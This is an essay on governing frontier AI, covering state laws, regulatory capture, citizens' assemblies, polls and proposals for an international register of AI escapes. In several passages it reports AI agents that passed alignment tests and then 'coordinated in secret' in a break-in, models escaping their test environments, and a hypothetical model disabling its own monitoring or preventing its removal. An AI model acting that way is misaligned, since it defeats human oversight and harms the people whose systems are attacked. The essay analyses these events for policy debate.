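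California and New York partly base their rules on the company rather than the model. Their laws set a revenue threshold for the company and require its framework to cover internal use. But the framework requirement applies only to companies that have also trained, or started to train, a model above the computing threshold. Deciding whether to regulate companies or models also doesn't settle how strict the rules should be. A law that regulates companies could still carry fines as modest as SB 53's.

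### Cost, incumbents, capture and delay

Companies complain that such laws are expensive, but the burden depends on a company's size. If compliance took 100 people and $30 million a year, it would use 0.06% of revenue at a company earning $50 billion, which is hardly a serious burden, and 6% at one that had just passed $500 million. The thresholds protect start-ups but not the medium-sized firms most likely to challenge the leaders.

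People become suspicious when a large company asks for regulation. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but after the Hugging Face attack it asked California to strengthen SB 53, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. It may have learned from the attack, or it may see an advantage in rules that its smaller rivals can't afford. Legislators don't need to know which, because they can make the duties grow with a company's size and refuse any proposal that would cost newcomers more than it costs OpenAI. Raising the maximum fine to a percentage of revenue, for instance, would not benefit the largest firms.

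Arnold and Llerena also worry that reporting rules could tempt companies not to look for risks. If a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, a careful company will have more to report than a careless one. They suggest minimum standards, regular reports, and letting companies combine and anonymise less serious findings.

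Regulatory capture is harder to deal with. New York will charge large developers for the cost of its AI office. They can't refuse to pay, which is better than the voluntary arrangements evaluators depend on, but a handful of companies will be financing their own supervisor. The European Commission calls private technical dialogues with developers its "first tool of choice". These can fix problems quickly, but they give outsiders little chance to tell whether the Commission's AI Office is persuading the companies or being persuaded by them.

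The usual protection against a captured regulator is to let someone else enforce the law. The American statutes provide little of this protection. Only California's attorney general can collect SB 53's penalties, and the RAISE Act expressly gives private citizens no right to sue. If an attorney general loses interest, or hopes for the industry's support in an election, the fines have no practical effect. Allowing a second public body to sue would reduce that risk without inviting thousands of private lawsuits.

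The complaint about slowness has the most evidence. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and its replacement took effect 15 months later and missed the first major incident. The European Commission could not enforce developers' duties until a year after they began, and it may still lack the staff to do so. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found its planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

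Supporters reply that regulators can update the details without a new law. When Mission Local asked about the attack, Newsom's office said that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". But the law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend yearly changes only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, not to the definition of a critical safety incident, which didn't cover the Hugging Face attack. New York's new office has wider power to write rules, but it probably can't use them to require reports of incidents that the statute's definition leaves out. Each legislature would have to change its own definition.

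## Oversight by citizens and by an international body

Voters can dismiss the legislators who wrote those definitions, but not the people who run Anthropic or OpenAI. The journalist Garrison Lovely writes in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) that "no one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance." In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies "without the consent of the people".

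The billion people who use chatbots chose to, but they didn't thereby agree to a risk of extinction, and people who never use chatbots would bear the same risk. Inventors don't usually need public consent, and nobody voted for the car or the printing press. But Lovely argues that if AI is as transformative as Amodei believes, a legitimate process would begin by deciding whether to build it at all. The objection about consent is therefore strongest against leaders who say the danger is enormous. Someone who thinks AI is an ordinary technology could reasonably reply that ordinary rules are enough.

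Amodei says he agrees about democracy, and wrote on 25 November that a constant theme of his essays is the need for AI "to be governed by legitimate democratic processes". But when a CBS interviewer asked him in September whether he would give the technology up to the government, he said he would give it to "the right combination of governments". He then said he didn't know about handing it over and suggested joint oversight, which would take years. He feared that one government could abuse AI as easily as one company could, an understandable fear after Anthropic's year with the Pentagon.

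Lovely's best reply is that democratic control that takes years may arrive after the decisions that matter, since Amodei has also written that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as next year. Lovely is less fair when he writes as if Amodei wants democratic control only eventually, because Amodei had just called for a law with audits and a speed limit in his second essay on pacing.

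The objection also has to account for Americans having elected a president who wants AI to go faster. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes a post in which Trump warned AI developers against slowing down and invoked Washington's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power". If an election is enough to make a decision legitimate, the race already has some legitimacy. Austin answers that Congress never chose this policy and that most of the public doesn't want it.

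### Handing decisions to AI

Amodei was responding to Mills's report *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026). Unnamed sources told Mills that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once doing so is safe. She also quoted Amodei as saying in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI where lives and safety are at stake. He has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions than AI would.

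Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be "okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. Musk has long predicted, without recommending it, that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors". Anthropic told Mills that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wants to surrender free will. According to Newsweek, he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task such as driving a car.

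That distinction is good, but it needs a test for the cases in between. A city that lets AI drive its buses can compare millions of journeys and bring back human drivers if the results are bad. Nobody can run a country millions of times to see how often the AI governs badly, and an AI with enough authority might be able to prevent its own removal. Whether people can take a power back seems to matter more than how important the power is, since a hospital could let AI make life-or-death diagnoses and still switch it off.

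The executives who defended human control did not say which decisions they would keep from AI, and their companies are building the same kind of system. They also disagree with Anthropic about whether people should give up some of their authority, but none of them has the standing to settle that question. A legitimate decision to give up that authority would have to come from the people themselves.

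### What polls can and can't settle

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each poll worded the question differently, which probably explains part of the range. Democrats were more worried than Republicans.

Austin cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 57% wanted immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards. Someone who mainly objects to a data centre near their house could have supported the pause. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% would support independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". That wording at least mentions a drawback, but not the one Trump talks about, which is losing to China.

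In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. The survey came before Trump's second term and the break-ins of 2026, but it suggests that people who distrust Altman or Musk don't necessarily want officials to take over from them.

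Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls indicate only broadly how people would judge particular proposals. Most respondents have never had to choose between a six-month delay and a weaker position against China, and a telephone call is a poor setting for making that choice for the first time.

### An assembly to set the pace

A citizens' assembly is meant to show what people would think if they had time and information. The organisers invite people by lottery, then choose among those who accept so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. Members hear from experts and advocates, argue in small groups, and vote on recommendations. DemocracyNext promotes assemblies, and its page *AI Governance* describes the aim as common ground that a large majority can accept.

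Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, want a global assembly of this kind to set the pace of frontier AI. Their essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) treats the AI race as a stag hunt, a problem from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. All of them would rather have the stag, so a hunter chases a hare only because he fears the others will.

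Suppose two companies each value a shared slowdown at 10 and racing at 4, whatever the other does, while a company that slows down alone gets nothing. If *p* is the chance that its rival slows down, a company should slow down when 10*p* > 4, or *p* is above 40%. With five rivals who decide independently and must all cooperate, it should slow down only when *p*⁵ > 0.4, which means being about 83% sure of each one, so even a little doubt about each rival can keep every company racing.

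Landemore and Tang conclude that the race needs assurance more than coercion. Assurance requires verification, which embedded evaluators could supply, and a witness all sides believe. Evaluators whom the labs bring in, and who apply the labs' own risk thresholds, can't reassure a rival government. The assembly would be the witness. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the labs and national governments. Its members would presumably rely on the evaluators' reports for most of what they knew about the models.

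The weak point is the claim about what each side wants. If, in the example, racing while the other company slows down were worth 12, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and even perfect assurance would not change that. According to Hendrix, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", and anyone who believes that is not in a stag hunt. Zuckerberg also opposed a coordinated slowdown. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader, which is probably true if the danger is as great as Amodei thinks. An assembly can help those who believe this to trust one another, but it would first have to persuade the others.

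Nobody would have to obey the result of a global deliberation, at least at the start. In her earlier essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore compares such a result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments and campaigners cite. She hopes that those who refuse to take part would lose access to joint safety research and favourable supplies of chips. But the United States and its allies control much of the supply of advanced chips, so the threat of losing chips would be less effective against them than against almost any other country.

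That essay also suggests a faster route. Chatbots would first ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, and produce a draft within months. People would then correct the draft in online discussions, and it could be replaced by national assemblies and then a global one convened by the United Nations. Landemore admits that the first stage would rely on the companies' own models. She cites an investigation in which *The Economist* compared 25 models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found that the models' answers were often more extreme than the average respondent's.

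### What happened to earlier assemblies' advice

Governments and other organisations had held almost 600 citizens' assemblies by November 2021, according to DemocracyNext, so there is plenty of evidence about them. Ordinary people can deal with difficult subjects, but governments are much less consistent in what they do with the assemblies' conclusions.

Ireland's citizens' assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 members and a judge as chair. It recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, parliament called a referendum, and 66% of voters agreed. In 2024, Irish voters heavily rejected two proposals on the family and care that also came from an assembly, though the government had changed the wording. Voters had the final say in both cases, so the assembly didn't need any power of its own.

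France's climate convention had no such guarantee. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 people chosen by lottery developed 149 proposals. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he immediately rejected three and his government weakened others. The members gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10.

A global assembly has been tried too. In 2021 organisers picked 100 places by a lottery weighted by population, recruited one person near each, and had them discuss the climate online for eleven weeks. The participants presented a declaration at that year's UN climate summit, but no government had to respond to it. Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* reports that a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly followed in September 2024, with support from Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu, among others.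 None of those three countries has a company at the frontier of AI development.

If an AI assembly also gave out 100 seats by population, about 17 would go to China, 18 to India and four to the United States. It's hard to imagine the US government letting such a body decide how fast American companies develop AI. The Chinese members might not feel free to criticise their own government's programme. If they stayed silent, the other members could not tell whether they agreed, and the assembly would be a less reliable witness.

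Time is also short. The French convention took nearly nine months, and in September Amodei feared a destructive swarm of AI agents within 6 to 12 months. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* proposes a sensible division of labour, in which an assembly sets limits in advance and officials act quickly within them. Afterwards, an assembly could judge whether the officials had kept to those limits. For example, it might decide that no company may continue a training run after a model disables its own monitoring, and leave a regulator to determine at short notice whether a model has done so.

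The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* questions the emphasis on random selection and deliberation, and calls for research on lasting publics instead. An assembly that disbands after its last meeting can't organise a strike or vote against a senator. Paris partly avoids this problem with a permanent assembly, one of the cases in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. In 2024 the city council adopted a bill on homelessness that the assembly's members had written. The council had the power to pass the bill, and the assembly would have continued if the council had not passed it.

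### The companies' own consultations

AI companies have already consulted the public on a large scale. The table is based mostly on Landemore, who advised OpenAI on its programme and wants the companies to do much more.

| Company and year | Who took part | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries, on harassment in virtual reality | Two smaller forums on generative AI, but no permanent body |
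| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans, on principles for Claude | A test model that was less biased in some areas; a small internal team, with a few outside experts, wrote the 2026 constitution |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Ten teams, from nearly 1,000 applicants, designing ways to consult the public | Prototypes, but nothing close to the scale of OpenAI's reach |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, on how they use AI and hope to use it | No role in writing the 2026 constitution |

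Anthropic's 2023 experiment is the most encouraging, because the public's principles seem to have improved the model as well as its legitimacy. But the company relied on its own staff again when it wrote the constitution that Claude now follows. OpenAI did slightly better in 2025, when it asked about 1,000 people how its models should behave and changed some of the published rules that they disagreed with.

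In each case the company chose the question and could ignore the answer. It never asked participants whether it should build a more capable model, or how fast. Lovely calls Anthropic's exercise little more than dressed-up "market research", which is harsh but mostly right about how little power it gave people. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes a set of "Democracy Levels" for judging how democratic such processes are. Such a scale would make it harder for a company to present a survey as shared control.

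According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have gone further, suggesting that a citizens' assembly be added to OpenAI's board or replace the appointed directors. Citizens would then have the legal power to dismiss Altman. The directors who dismissed him in 2023 had the same power, but he returned because the staff and Microsoft wouldn't accept the decision. An assembly might do better, because the staff would find it more awkward to defy a cross-section of the public than a handful of directors. But its members would depend on management for information at least as much as Kolter's committee does. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, preferred to let the current companies "define reasonable boundaries", making the familiar argument that they have the expertise.

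### New York's council asks about the worst case

Elected bodies can question companies without waiting for a new institution. On 5 October all 51 members of the New York City Council held a hearing on AI safety, their first meeting in this form since 2022, and considered ten bills. Stan (2026) reports in *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* that policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not put a number on the worst-case risk. SpaceX's AI company ignored a subpoena, and the council's speaker, Julie Menin, said she would go to court.

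An airline or a nuclear plant has to estimate the chance of a disaster and explain its method before it may operate. An AI company can operate without an estimate, as four of them had to admit publicly at the hearing. Their silence on the number isn't damning by itself, since even Hinton has called his own estimate a gut feeling, and a policy officer who invented a figure would have told the council nothing.

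Three former researchers were more forthcoming. Coxon said that AI now writes most of the companies' code and that people don't check it very carefully. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, as saying that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had reasonable scores on alignment tests, "and yet they formed a swarm and coordinated in secret". If he is right, a company that relied on those scores would have missed the danger, and so would an auditor who only checked that the company had run the tests.

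Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, says he sent Hassabis 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures, hoping to stop or change Google's deal with the Pentagon. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, and Google signed the deal before the executives had finished. This is one unhappy former employee's account, but it fits the suspicion that Hassabis's good intentions had little influence on Google's business.

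A city council can't halt a training run in another state, and its subpoena evidently didn't intimidate SpaceX. But it can make people testify in public about things that companies would rather discuss privately. Turner and Kokotajlo both appeared under subpoena, and calling them required no new AI law.

### An international record of failures

Turner also criticised Hassabis's idea of an industry-funded oversight body. Austin reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are now building one, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate incident reports and pre-release tests. The companies say they modelled it on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin objects that a federal agency supervises the stockbrokers' body, whereas nobody would supervise this one.

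More than 400 scientists, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed an independent alternative on 13 October. Their open letter, which Nichols (2026) describes in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, asks for an international body that would do two main things:

1. It would set common standards for containment, meaning the measures that keep a model inside its test environment.
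2. It would receive a report of every security incident in which containment failed, keep a record, and eventually publish it.

The body would have less authority than the word "regulator" suggests, because neither power would let it enter a laboratory, stop a run or remove anyone. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, said it came out of conversations between AI and security researchers about models that escape during tests.

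The narrowness has advantages. The Hugging Face attack fell outside California's complicated definition of a reportable incident, but it is much simpler to determine whether a model got out of its test environment. Under a rule like the scientists', OpenAI would presumably have had to report many of the losses of control that, according to California's complaint, it never disclosed.

Such a body also wouldn't depend entirely on the companies' honesty if it accepted reports from victims. Hugging Face announced its break-in before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. But victims can't report a model that escapes its test and stays inside the company, and such cases may give the earliest warning.

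Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a stronger "technology stability board", which would collect reports and also regulate testing, evaluation and release. Governments that would accept a register might refuse a body that could delay their companies' products, so the scientists may have been wise to ask for less.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants governments to begin with principles. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

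The G20 is a good place to try, because both the United States and China belong to it. But it works by consensus, so either can block a text, and it has no inspectors or courts. The principle of human control may also be too easy to endorse, since Amodei, Altman and Wang all say they favour it and still quarrelled about it in November. The parts on disclosure and independent checks would commit governments to more, provided the final text specifies who checks and what a company must disclose. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so a slow negotiation could delay binding rules in Britain.

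The United Nations is the obvious alternative, and the Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants it to include citizen deliberation in its discussions of AI. But António Guterres, who has often said that AI must remain under human control, is stepping down as secretary-general, and the United States and China can each veto a candidate to replace him. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of his successor as critical.

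### How far nuclear inspection is a model

People who want an international body with real powers usually cite the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. Countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check these declarations using seals, cameras and samples. If they find a violation, the agency reports it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

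The International Atomic Energy Agency can't stop a country from building a bomb. It reported North Korea to the UN Security Council in 1993, but North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty ten years later and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors also missed Iraq's secret programme, which came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. These failures led to better inspection rules, and the system has probably still helped to keep the number of nuclear powers small. A bigger problem for AI is that the treaty doesn't oblige the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept the same inspections, since an AI agency that exempted the United States and China would have almost nothing to inspect.

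AI development in the two countries would also be harder to inspect than a reactor. Plutonium gives off radiation, but a model is a file that someone can copy in minutes. The computers are easier to find. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second does about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations in that time takes about 29,000 chips. They would need a large building and enough electricity for a town. Inspectors could count the chips, but they couldn't tell from outside whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. The same run takes fewer chips as they get faster, and developers can also improve a finished model with far less computing, so a limit on training runs would gradually miss more of the danger.

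A closer precedent may be the treaty on intermediate-range missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987. American inspectors spent 13 years outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, checking what came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The two enemies did not need to trust each other, because each could check for itself. Landemore and Tang want much the same assurance. But the treaty took about six years to negotiate, and a missile is easier to recognise than a dangerous training run.

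Inspectors who watch an AI company closely enough might also learn how to copy its work. In June the Commerce Department tried to keep all foreign nationals from using Fable. Under international inspection, it would have to give Chinese inspectors access to the training of a more capable model, and China would have to admit American inspectors to DeepSeek or Alibaba. Inspectors could check computing records instead of the models, or come from a country both sides accept, but they would then see less.

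A shared register of escapes requires much less trust. Neither government would have to reveal how its companies train their models, and each has a selfish reason to want the other's reports, because an agent that escapes from a laboratory in Hangzhou or San Francisco can attack computers in both countries. The register would not slow anyone down, but it might give the two governments a common list of incidents to argue about, which they would need before they could agree on a limit.
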